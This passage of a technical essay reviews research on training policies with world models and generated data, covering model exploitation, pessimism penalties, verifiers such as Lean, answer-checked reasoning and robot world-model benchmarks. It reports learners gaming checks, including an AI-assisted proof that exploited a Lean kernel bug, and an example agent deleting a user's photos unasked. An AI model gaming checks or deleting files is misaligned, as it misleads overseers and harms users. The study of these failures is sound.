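where R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. If the reward is up to 1 per step, this grows linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward is capped, it doesn't grow at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with length. With experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth can return.

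This result considerably weakens the compounding argument for learners that copy, but it doesn't affect the identifiability argument, because it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the expert at what the expert was already doing.

### Why practice makes errors worse

Training a policy for reward inside a world model steers it toward states that the model overrates, because inside the model those states are indistinguishable from good ones. Suppose a model evaluates 100 actions whose true value is 0, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, but its estimate for the highest-rated action will be about 2.5. This overestimate grows as the policy searches through more alternatives.

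In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies to make simulated robots hop, run and walk. They trained the policies in a model learned from recordings, with no safeguards, and tested them in the true simulator as training went on. The policies improved at first, but after a few hundred updates they could get worse quickly, apparently because they were exploiting the model's mistakes. Even so, at their best they often matched the strongest methods that used no model, which is evidence against the view that learned models are worthless outside the data.

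Zhu and colleagues found similarly mixed results with language models that call software tools. On one benchmark, an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 69% of the time by itself and 22.5% when it always followed its world model. On another, following the world model raised the success rate from 65% to 67%.

This objection applies much more to some projects than to others. The DreamGen robot copied a fixed set of videos and never searched for actions that the video model would overrate. Dreamer 4, one of the optimists' best results, did train its policy inside its model, but it also penalized the policy for straying from human play, which is a version of the remedy that sceptics propose.

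### Pessimism as a remedy

The remedy is pessimism, which means treating what the model doesn't know as if it were bad. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step inside the model:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model might be about action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily that estimate is penalized. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is a lower bound on its return in the real environment, so a policy that scores well under the penalty will also do well in the real environment.

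Kidambi and colleagues use a cutoff instead. They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. A policy that reaches an unknown pair is sent to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward.

Both methods estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same recordings. The networks should agree where there are many recordings and tend to differ where there are none, because no data constrains their predictions there. MOReL trains four networks and counts a pair as unknown if any two predictions are too far apart. In the original MOPO, each network also predicts the spread of its own answer, and the method uses the largest of these spreads, though the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual penalty as ensemble disagreement.

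The models in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. They have the same data and usually the same design, so they may fill a gap in the data with the same assumption. Yu and colleagues' proof assumes that someone can supply a valid error estimate u, and they acknowledge that the estimate they use in practice has no theoretical guarantee. A sceptic who doesn't trust a model's prediction for an untried action has little reason to trust its estimate of its own error there.

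Pessimism also can't supply information that the recordings lack. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments every method that learns only from the recordings falls short of the best policy. This shortfall is proportional to how often the best policy does things that the recordings don't contain, and it grows almost as fast as the square of the effective horizon.

In practice, pessimism works well enough to count against the strictest position, since a policy can benefit from going beyond the data if it is penalized for the risk. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rewarded it for jumping instead. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO scored 4,017. Practice without the penalty scored 2,971, with much more variation between runs, and the best method that kept close to the recorded actions scored 1,070.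 In a similar test, a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run straight had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, a little above the best recording at 2,312, while practice without the penalty scored only 14.

These recordings came from an agent's entire training run, including its early attempts, so they contained many different actions. MOPO did worse on recordings from a single half-trained policy. It scored 18 on those with a simulated walker, while a method that stayed close to the data scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions varied too little, which fits the theory that a model needs varied actions to learn their effects.

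Other researchers have since applied the penalty to real robots, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). If an agent can still collect data, uncertainty can also be a reason to explore. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues discard imagined rollouts when an ensemble of models disagrees too much, but they also reward the agent for exploring places where the models disagree. In a driving simulator, their agent drove 502 meters on average, compared with 391 for the standard method. Its crash intensity rose by about the same proportion, from 2,449 to 3,064, so the method did not clearly make driving safer.

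### What happens when the model is perfect

Model errors do not fully explain why these policies fail, because the policies can fail even with a perfect model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. On recordings of a hopping robot controlled by a mix of good and mediocre policies, the best existing method's score fell from 112.6 to 6.1, where 100 is roughly expert level. The method lost more than 80% of its score on five of nine datasets. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so methods that penalize uncertainty apply no penalty, and they all become the same failing procedure.

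The cause was the short rollouts that researchers use to limit compounding error. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after k steps. Some states are so far from the recordings that the agent can reach them only on the last step, and Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The agent estimates the long-term value Q of each action with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

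which corrects the value at s by using the value at the next state s′. An edge-of-reach state appears only as s′, because the rollout ends before the agent can act there. Its value affects other estimates but never gets corrected. If it happens to be too high, the policy heads towards it, and the overestimate spreads back through the earlier states.

They confirmed this in a simple world where a point moves around a plane. An agent trained on 10-step rollouts of a 30-step task, with perfect dynamics, ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge. Supplying the correct values for the edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although these were only 0.4% of the states in training. For realistic tasks, where no one knows the correct values, they trained an ensemble of value estimators and used the lowest estimate. With this change, the hopping robot scored 110.1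 under the learned model and 107.2 under the true one.

On these benchmarks, then, researchers were mostly wrong to blame inaccurate models. The penalties they added for uncertainty helped largely because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states also are. In the runs that failed, the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have justified them, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

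This result means that a policy's failure after practice in a world model is weak evidence against the model. Sims and colleagues could find the real cause because they could swap in the true simulator, which developers who work with the real world don't have. The result doesn't show that models are reliable about untried actions. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, and that model errors may matter more elsewhere. The edge-of-reach problem also doesn't affect a robot that only copies generated videos, since it has no value estimates to inflate.

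## The case for using only generated behavior that passes an outside check

On the middle view, developers can check each generated trajectory, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. Even a generator that is usually wrong can then supply good data, so developers don't have to settle the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about how far to trust it.

The argument depends on answers being easier to check than to produce, which they often are. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a minute that a finished grid follows the rules. The most developed example is in mathematics, where people and AI systems write proofs in a programming language called Lean and a computer can check them. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that the language suits AI because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel applies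 the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

Under the middle position, the checker also supplies new information, which answers the sceptics' main objection that recordings contain none about actions nobody took. In information theory, a verdict that occurs with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. If 2% of a generator's attempts are good and a perfect checker judges them, each pass carries 5.6 bits and each failure only 0.03. The learner gains the information from the passes by training on them.

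But the checker needs a source of information other than the generator's data. A checker trained only on recordings of the warehouse robot lifting boxes by the sides couldn't determine whether a lid would hold. Pulling on the lid of a real box would show whether that box's lid holds.

### How strict the checker must be

Suppose a generator produces N samples and a share p of them are good. The checker passes a share a of the good samples and a share b of the bad ones. It then keeps paN good samples and (1 − p)bN bad ones, so the purity of the kept data, meaning the share that is good, is

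purity = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Purity, the share of kept samples that are good, can be low when the behavior is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 samples are good (p), and the checker keeps 90% of the good samples (a) and 5% of the bad ones (b). It then keeps 18 of the 20 good samples and 49 of the 980 bad ones, so the purity is only 27%, even though the checker judges 95% of all samples correctly. If b falls to 0.1%, the checker keeps only about one bad sample and the purity rises to 95%.

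The formula is easier to use when written as odds. Checking multiplies the odds that a sample is good, p/(1 − p), by a/b. If good samples become ten times rarer, b has to fall roughly tenfold to keep the same purity. The table assumes a = 90%.

| Good samples before checking (p) | Purity if b = 5% | Purity if b = 0.1% | Largest b that gives 95% purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
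| 2% | 27% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% | 0.005% |

The checker must be stricter when p, the share of generated examples that are correct, is lower. More novel behavior usually needs a stricter checker because generators tend to do worse the further they get from their training data, as Kang and colleagues found with their rolling balls. But human raters passed more than 70% of the adapted DreamGen model's videos of new behaviors, and at that rate a fairly lenient checker would do.

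A stricter checker usually rejects more good samples too. Suppose the change that cuts b to 0.1% also cuts a to 30%. The purity is still 86%, but the checker now keeps only 6 of the 20 good samples. To get 1,000 good trajectories, a developer would have to generate about 167,000 instead of 56,000. At DreamGen's rate of 20 minutes of processor time per trajectory, that would take about 56,000 hours instead of 19,000. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves for a simple statistical model that tightening a check can even make the learner worse, partly because fewer samples pass.

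A second checker can help, but it adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each have a = 90% and b = 5% and make their mistakes independently, a sample that passes both is good 87% of the time in the 2% example.

No checker can help if p is zero, because the generator produces nothing good to keep. The middle position therefore still depends on a generator that sometimes gets things right.

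### AlphaProof and the nearly perfect checker

AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, learned largely from proofs it had found itself. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the process. People have written relatively little mathematics in the formal language Lean, so the company adapted its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean from ordinary language. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each one, and whenever the result passed Lean's automatic check, AlphaProof trained on it and moved on to harder problems.

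Lean's b is very close to zero, so almost all the kept proofs are valid however small p is. AlphaProof could fail thousands of times on a problem without harming its training data, although the failures still used computing time.

Mistakes in the translations do little harm either, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid problem, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* points out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such checks, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The attempt accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It would be useless to someone who wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would still give AlphaProof a good exercise in finding a disproof.

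Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first translated the six problems into formal mathematical language. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

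*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also trained on millions of variations of each problem, which it generated during the competition. This took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

Other developers use the same kind of loop. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) generates 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, then rewards those that Lean accepts and penalizes those it rejects. AI systems can also go well beyond human examples when an exact checker is available. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used an internal AI model in November 2026 to produce a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis,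 which no person had proved.

### Learning from an answer key

Most reasoning isn't written in Lean, but many questions have known answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such questions in *STaR* to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They showed it a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a large set. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it and repeated the process with the improved model.

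This loop stalls when the model can't solve any new questions, which is the p = 0 problem again. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint and asking it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained on this reasoning as if the model had never seen the hint. GPT-2, an older model, was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it scored 89.5% on addition with numbers of one to five digits. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums with nine- and ten-digit numbers, a length it had never trained on. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when trained only to give answers.

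Developers now use many versions of this method under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves performance on the real task. It also notes that even an answer key can reject good work, such as a correct answer in an unexpected format.

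In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, in this way. The model gave more correct answers as training went on, but throughout, about 30% of the solutions that reached a correct answer contained flawed reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key checks only the final answer, but the learner imitates the whole solution. If "good" means soundly reasoned, b is the chance that unsound reasoning ends in the right answer. With blind guessing, b would be 50% for a true-or-false question and 20% for a question with five options. For the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it would be 0.1%.

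Checking only the final answer can fail when a model can reach it by guessing. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) applied STaR to logic puzzles where guesses are often right. Training on all the reasoning that reached correct answers did not meaningfully improve the model, but training on reasoning whose steps a logic tool had certified did. This is good evidence for using only generated behavior that passes an outside check, because the two versions differed mainly in how strict the check was.

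Flawed reasoning also leads to correct answers on AIME problems, where guessing alone would almost never succeed. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people examine solutions by a small model trained on answers alone, and found six kinds of flawed reasoning behind correct answers. One kind is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", where the model writes some confused working and then suddenly gives the correct result.

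Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. So b can be much higher than we would estimate from the number of possible answers.

Stronger models make these mistakes less often, but the best models of 2025 still made them. On a set of 32 hard questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions on which all of their small model's correct answers had flawed reasoning.

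The same flaw occurs outside mathematics. In *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right answer to a question about magnets after mistaking a repelling pair for an attracting one. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes the same problem in multiple-choice medical questions. Checks on robot behavior could have a similar flaw. A check that the drawer is open at the end of a video would pass a trajectory in which the arm goes through the table to reach the handle.

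Ding and colleagues found that flawed solutions speed up learning at first, when the model can't yet produce many sound ones, but hold it back later. In a trial, penalizing them slowed early progress but led to clearly better AIME scores. Mang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a separate marking scheme for each problem, which also scored the reasoning. After this training, the model solved 62.6% of AIME problems with both a correct answer and sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone.

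Checking the reasoning isn't exact, however. In a test described in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 26% of a model's correct solutions had flawed reasoning. A second model scored every step, and the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 correct solutions, this filter would discard about 173 flawed ones and 327 sound ones, and 18% of the remaining 500 would still be flawed. In the formula, the share of sound solutions kept (a) is 56% and the share of flawed ones kept (b) is 34%, so the filter is far less accurate than Lean. These figures are approximate, because a language model also judged which solutions were flawed.

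Answer-checked training may also make models overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that such training often makes a model's confidence a less reliable indicator of whether its answers are right.

### When the check can be fooled

The purity formula treats b as fixed, but training can raise it. A learner rewarded for passing the check will become more likely to do whatever passes, including exploiting loopholes. Policies that practice inside a world model exploit its errors in the same way. A value of b measured before training may therefore be much too low afterwards.

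Even Lean has had loopholes. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes an account of an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but someone could write a proof that exploited it and a different bug in nanoda at the same time, as Kumar demonstrated. Two checkers are safer than one, but their errors may not be independent if someone is trying to fool both.

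A sound check can also cover less than people assume. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena estimates that about 38 of these files do not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said they did, but a developer who kept every paper with Lean code would keep some main results that Lean had not checked.

### Tasks without an exact checker

A video model can generate a clip of a robot squeezing a cup in minutes, but checking whether the cup would crack is harder because it requires knowledge of the cup. *Grounded-Dreamer*, described earlier, replays trajectories in a simulator, which can catch an arm passing through a table. The simulator is less reliable for friction, soft materials and breakage, which it only approximates. The most reliable check is to run the trajectory on a real robot, but if that succeeds, the developer has a real recording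 and no longer needs the generated one.

Developers could instead use a checker that is easy to run and measure its error rate with real trials. This is practical for a lenient checker, but a strict one requires many trials. To be 95% confident that b is below 0.1%, developers would need to show the checker about 3,000 trajectories known to be bad and see it reject every one. Software tests can supply 3,000 failures overnight, but a robot would have to fail 3,000 times under supervision. Hardly anyone would run such trials with a truck driving the wrong way down a highway.

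Ethical judgement has no answer key either. Developers often use rubrics (written lists of criteria) for tasks without a single right answer, such as writing or health advice. A rubric makes the standard explicit, so people can criticize and improve it. But if a language model both writes and applies the rubric, it may share the mistakes of the model that generated the behavior. In the earlier example, a software agent deleted a user's old photographs to free up disk space. A test of whether the job finished would pass that transcript. A rubric that forbids deleting personal files without permission would reject it, provided its author had thought to include that rule.

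## How well generators predict the results of untried actions

How strictly generated examples must be checked depends on how often the generator is right. In 2026 several teams measured this, mostly in robotics, for actions that recordings seldom show. Many of these actions are failures, so a common test changes one detail of a successful recording so that the action should fail, such as having the gripper let go too early, and compares a world model's prediction with what should happen. Most current models do badly on such tests. Training them on failures helps more than a strict sceptic would expect, but it has not fixed the problem.

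### Misread scenes, ignored actions and impossible events

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) introduces MMBench2, a dataset for studying these errors. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. Every task has a simulator, so Hansen and Wang could always check what an action would really have done. The recordings deliberately include random actions, degraded expert play and people playing freely. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

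The model has three parts. An encoder compresses each image into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder turns that code back into an image. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of failure:

- Misperceived scenes come from the encoder and decoder. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The prediction is then wrong before anyone has moved.
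- Ignored actions come from the dynamics network, which predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. To detect this, Hansen and Wang swap actions between recordings. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- Diverging scenes appear over several steps, when a rollout reaches events that can't happen. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. A rollout counts as diverged if it matches the real images no better than a frozen copy of the last frame.

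Ignored actions are probably the worst of these for a policy that practices inside the model. If every action leads to the same future, the policy can't learn which action is better.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals, which need no extra training and no knowledge of the true outcome. One decodes the predicted code ẑ into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the code has moved:

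u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

When the model can't represent a scene properly, its reconstruction tends to differ from the original. The other two signals rely on the dynamics network starting each prediction from random noise and refining it in steps. Flow instability measures how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps. Seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from the same past and action but different noise. All three signals rise when there is a lot of motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion.

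On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the real rollout error, measured against a frozen frame. Motion accounts for some of this correlation because it affects both the signals and the error. A frozen frame is hard to beat when little is moving, and dividing by a small amount of motion makes the signals large. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at picking out diverged scenes, while motion alone scored 0.93. The signals were more useful for picking out ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80 for motion.

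Those sequences came from tasks in the training set. The ten unseen tasks were much harder, and the model's rollouts on them had about 18 times the squared error of a frozen frame. The round-trip signal was useful as a warning, averaging 3.9 on the unseen tasks and 1.3 on ten familiar ones.

Hansen and Wang then adapted the model with 50 real trajectories per task, collected in different ways. In the "curiosity" version, the agent went wherever the round-trip signal was highest. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well an agent does when it plans with the model. An agent that acted randomly, without any model, scored 0.118.

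| Source of the 50 trajectories | Squared error relative to a frozen frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.86 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.54 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.52 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.41 | 0.362 |

Fifty trajectories were enough to make the pictures far more accurate in every case, but planning got worse when the trajectories contained random actions or no actions. Each score averages only 30 episodes, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, more accurate pictures evidently don't guarantee better predictions about the actions that matter.

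### Optimism bias

A model that has seen a thousand grasps succeed may show the next one succeeding too, whatever the gripper does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this *optimism bias* and define it as the chance that a world model predicts success for actions that must fail. They start with actions that achieve a goal g and spoil them. Let Y(v, g) be 1 if a video v shows the goal achieved and 0 if it doesn't. The optimism bias of a world model W is then

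OB(W) = E[ Y(v̂, g) | Y(v\*, g) = 0 ],

where v̂ is the video that the model generates for the spoiled actions and v\* is what would really happen. The average covers different scenes, goals and kinds of spoiling. A score of 0 means the model always shows the failure, and 1 means it always shows success. Yang and colleagues spoil actions in six ways: the robot grips too weakly, releases too early, lets the object slip while carrying it, wobbles on contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots on the approach.

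Their explanation is that a model's prediction mixes two influences:

p_W(v | o₀, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o₀) · p_residual(v | o₀, a).

The prior is what usually follows a scene like the starting image o₀. In robot data, a gripper above a cup is usually about to lift it. The residual is how the action a changes that outcome. If the residual is weak, the model shows the gripper lifting the cup even when a never closes the gripper.

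Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations and found optimism biases from 13% to 87%. Nine of the 12 predicted success more than half the time. Larger models were not reliably better. DreamDojo, a robot world model, had a bias of 51% with 2 billion parameters and 87% with 14 billion. Further training on recordings of a humanoid robot's successful attempts raised the smaller version's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but it also raised the optimism bias from 51% to 77%. This is a bad sign for projects like DreamGen, which adapt a video model similarly.

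Models that take written instructions mostly did better than models that take motor commands. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the written instructions describe the failure. A model can presumably follow an instruction to let go early more easily than it can detect a small change in a list of joint positions.

I would not rely much on the exact percentages. The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks when given good actions, yet it supposedly showed success for 87% of bad ones. The two scores can't be based on the same standard of success. The benchmark compares each spoiled rollout with the model's rollout for the original actions, so a high bias may partly mean that the video hardly changed.

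Yang and colleagues also assumed that the spoiled actions would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of spoiled demonstrations in a simulator, at various severities, and 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. The study then examined the values that a released world model gave the 484 real failures, where higher values mean that success looks more likely. The model gave 79% of the failures a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the successful originals, so it barely distinguished between them.

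Low optimism can also be misleading, because a model that predicts failure for everything has no optimism bias but is useless. On a set of longer tasks, the same kind of model scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also scored 99.7% of successes at or below 0.5.

### Predictions compared with real executions

Real failures by people and robots are messier than artificially spoiled demonstrations. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded real attempts at picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave seven world models the first image and all the recorded actions from each attempt, then compared the generated videos with what actually happened. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes, and about 40% of their segments are failed attempts.

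The table gives scores out of 100 for the five models that Duan and colleagues tested on a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2. The overall score is the average of three scores, which measure whether the physical outcomes are right, whether the arms and objects are in the right places, and how accurately the model draws them.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Physical outcome, full episode |
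|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 |

Every model got worse over time, as the theory of compounding error predicts. By the end, the four weaker models ranked in the reverse of their order at 30 seconds, so a short test is a poor guide for choosing a model for long rollouts.

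GE-Sim 2.0 is clearly the best of these. Over full episodes, it scored 96.96 for the motion of the robot's arms across three cameras but only 60.26 for physical outcomes, such as what the arms did to the fruit. About 60% of the segments were successes, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding might get a similar score for outcomes, depending on the criteria. The other models also predicted the arms better than the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arms and 45.4 for the objects.

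This makes sense, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, but what happens to the object depends on friction, weight and the exact point of contact, which are hard to see in an image. GE-Sim 2.0 also had an advantage because its base model had trained on an earlier version of the same robot. On a different robot, its overall score for full episodes was 51.19.

Average success rates can hide these errors. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares generated rollouts of robot policies with reference executions. Some world models predicted success rates fairly accurately but mispredicted which failures occurred or when. They also often underestimated how much a change in the scene would affect success. Such a model might still rank policies correctly, but a learner trained on its generated failures would learn from failures that differ from those that actually occur.

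Generators that also invent the actions have similar trouble with contact. In *RoboWM-Bench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had video models generate people and robots doing household tasks, converted the motion into robot commands and ran the commands in a simulator. In one video, an object rises when fingers merely touch it. In another, a hand opens a drawer with a motion that closes the drawer when the simulated robot repeats it. The best general video model, Wan 2.6, averaged 77% success over eight tasks when it generated human hands and 23% over eight tasks when it generated a robot arm. Nearly all the real videos put through the same process worked, so the conversion was not the main problem. Yet all the models scored close to the maximum on an existing test of visual plausibility.

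Generators are improving, but not steadily. In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model, Predict2 and the newer Predict2.5. They adapted each to predict actions and trained a policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The policy based on the older model succeeded 95.45% of the time, and the one based on the newer model 86.70%. On the longest tasks, the rates were 89.6% and 69.4%.

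The newer model also made more objects appear or vanish in videos of a humanoid robot, about 21 per 100 frames compared with 11 for the older model. Khose and colleagues suspect that these invented objects explain the worse policy, but they note that they tested only one pair of models. On videos of a different robot, the newer model was slightly better than the older one. The older model ranked first of five on the humanoid but last on the other robot, so a developer can't safely choose a generator based on its results on a different robot.

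### Whether recording failures would fix it

A good argument for optimism is that the models predict success because they were trained mostly on successes, so recording more failures should fix the problem. Hansen and Wang take this view and conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their results suggest that variety matters more than quantity, since the number of frames recorded for a task predicted where the model would fail only slightly better than chance.

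Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested this remedy on a large scale in simulation. They took successful grasps and changed the gripper's position, its angle or the moment it closed, which gave about 62,000 trajectories of objects being lifted, pushed, tilted and dropped. They first measured five existing models on 16-frame clips. The best model predicted object motion only 10% more accurately than a frozen image, and two were less accurate than the frozen image.

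Zhao and colleagues then trained models on about 25,600 segments from these trajectories, nearly half of them from failed attempts. Combined with two added training objectives that focus on the objects, this training cut the object error of Cosmos 3 Nano by 28%, and by 35% for objects that were not in the new data. They also had the model predict the results of two different actions from the same starting point and measured the error in the predicted difference. A frozen image, which implies that the choice of action makes no difference, had an error of 6.06. The original model had a higher error, 7.35. After training, the error was 4.17, and nearly all of the improvement came from the data.

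That is strong evidence for the coverage view, but the same training didn't help every model. It raised DreamDojo's object error from 9.57 pixels to 11.62. The improvement was also smaller on real videos. Cosmos 3 Nano's squared image error fell by roughly 14% on 300 recordings of real robot failures.

The kind of failure developers record also matters. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of a world model on 140 ordinary failures by a robot policy and another on 140 spoiled demonstrations that had failed when executed. The gap between the values given to successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. The test set also consisted of spoiled demonstrations, which probably exaggerates the difference between the models.

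Xu and colleagues give a short proof of why ordinary failures might teach so little. The problem is the same as in the linear system described earlier, when the recorded actions follow a fixed rule. If that rule is a = π(x) in situation x, then for any predictor f(x, a) there is another predictor

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that ignores the action and fits the recordings equally well. Adding failures doesn't change this if each one comes from its own situation, because the model can learn that some situations end badly without learning why. A spoiled demonstration shares its beginning with a successful one, so the model has to use the action to tell them apart. The proof shows only what the data allow. A real network may still learn to use the action.

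With its full set of spoiled demonstrations, the method reduced optimism from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. On a real robot arm moving a cup, failures that looked like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. However, false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38% in the main simulated test, and training on the cup did not clearly help with a cube. The repaired model was also no better at controlling the robot. It succeeded on 96.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 96.8% for a model trained for the same time on the original data.

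The WorldOracle results are also some evidence against the coverage view. Duan and colleagues adapted their models for the AgiBot robot with 1,779 episodes in which about 20% of the segments were failed or clumsy attempts. Four of the five models still scored below 43 for physical outcomes over full episodes. Perhaps 30 hours of recordings was too little, or perhaps the failures were the less useful kind.

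To settle the matter, researchers would need to test models on a kind of failure that was missing from their training data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, explain what such a test should measure. Ordinary video prediction estimates

P(future | history),

which a model can get right by knowing what people usually do. Choosing between actions requires

P(future | history, do(actions)),

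where "do" means that someone sets the actions deliberately, whatever the person in the recordings would have done. Researchers can measure this by returning a robot to the same starting position many times and trying a different action each time.

They could then leave one kind of failure out of the training data, add more and more failures of other kinds, and measure the model's error on the missing kind. If the error fell to about that of a model trained on the missing kind, without more false alarms, then recording failures would solve the problem, because the model could learn about some failures from others. If the error levelled off much higher, developers would have to record every kind of failure they care about, and the sceptics would be largely right.

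In simulation, Zhao and colleagues trained models on two of their three kinds of change to the grasp and tested them on the third. The error for objects was within 3% of the best result from any mixture of training data, but the error for the gripper was 6% to 13% higher. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with their spoiled demonstrations and found that some kinds of failure carried over much better than others. I think these results favor trusting predictions of failures that resemble the recorded ones, such as a grasp that misses to the left when the recordings show it twisted. Neither team tested its models on an unseen failure with very different physics, such as a cup that breaks.

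## Whether training can be protected from generator errors

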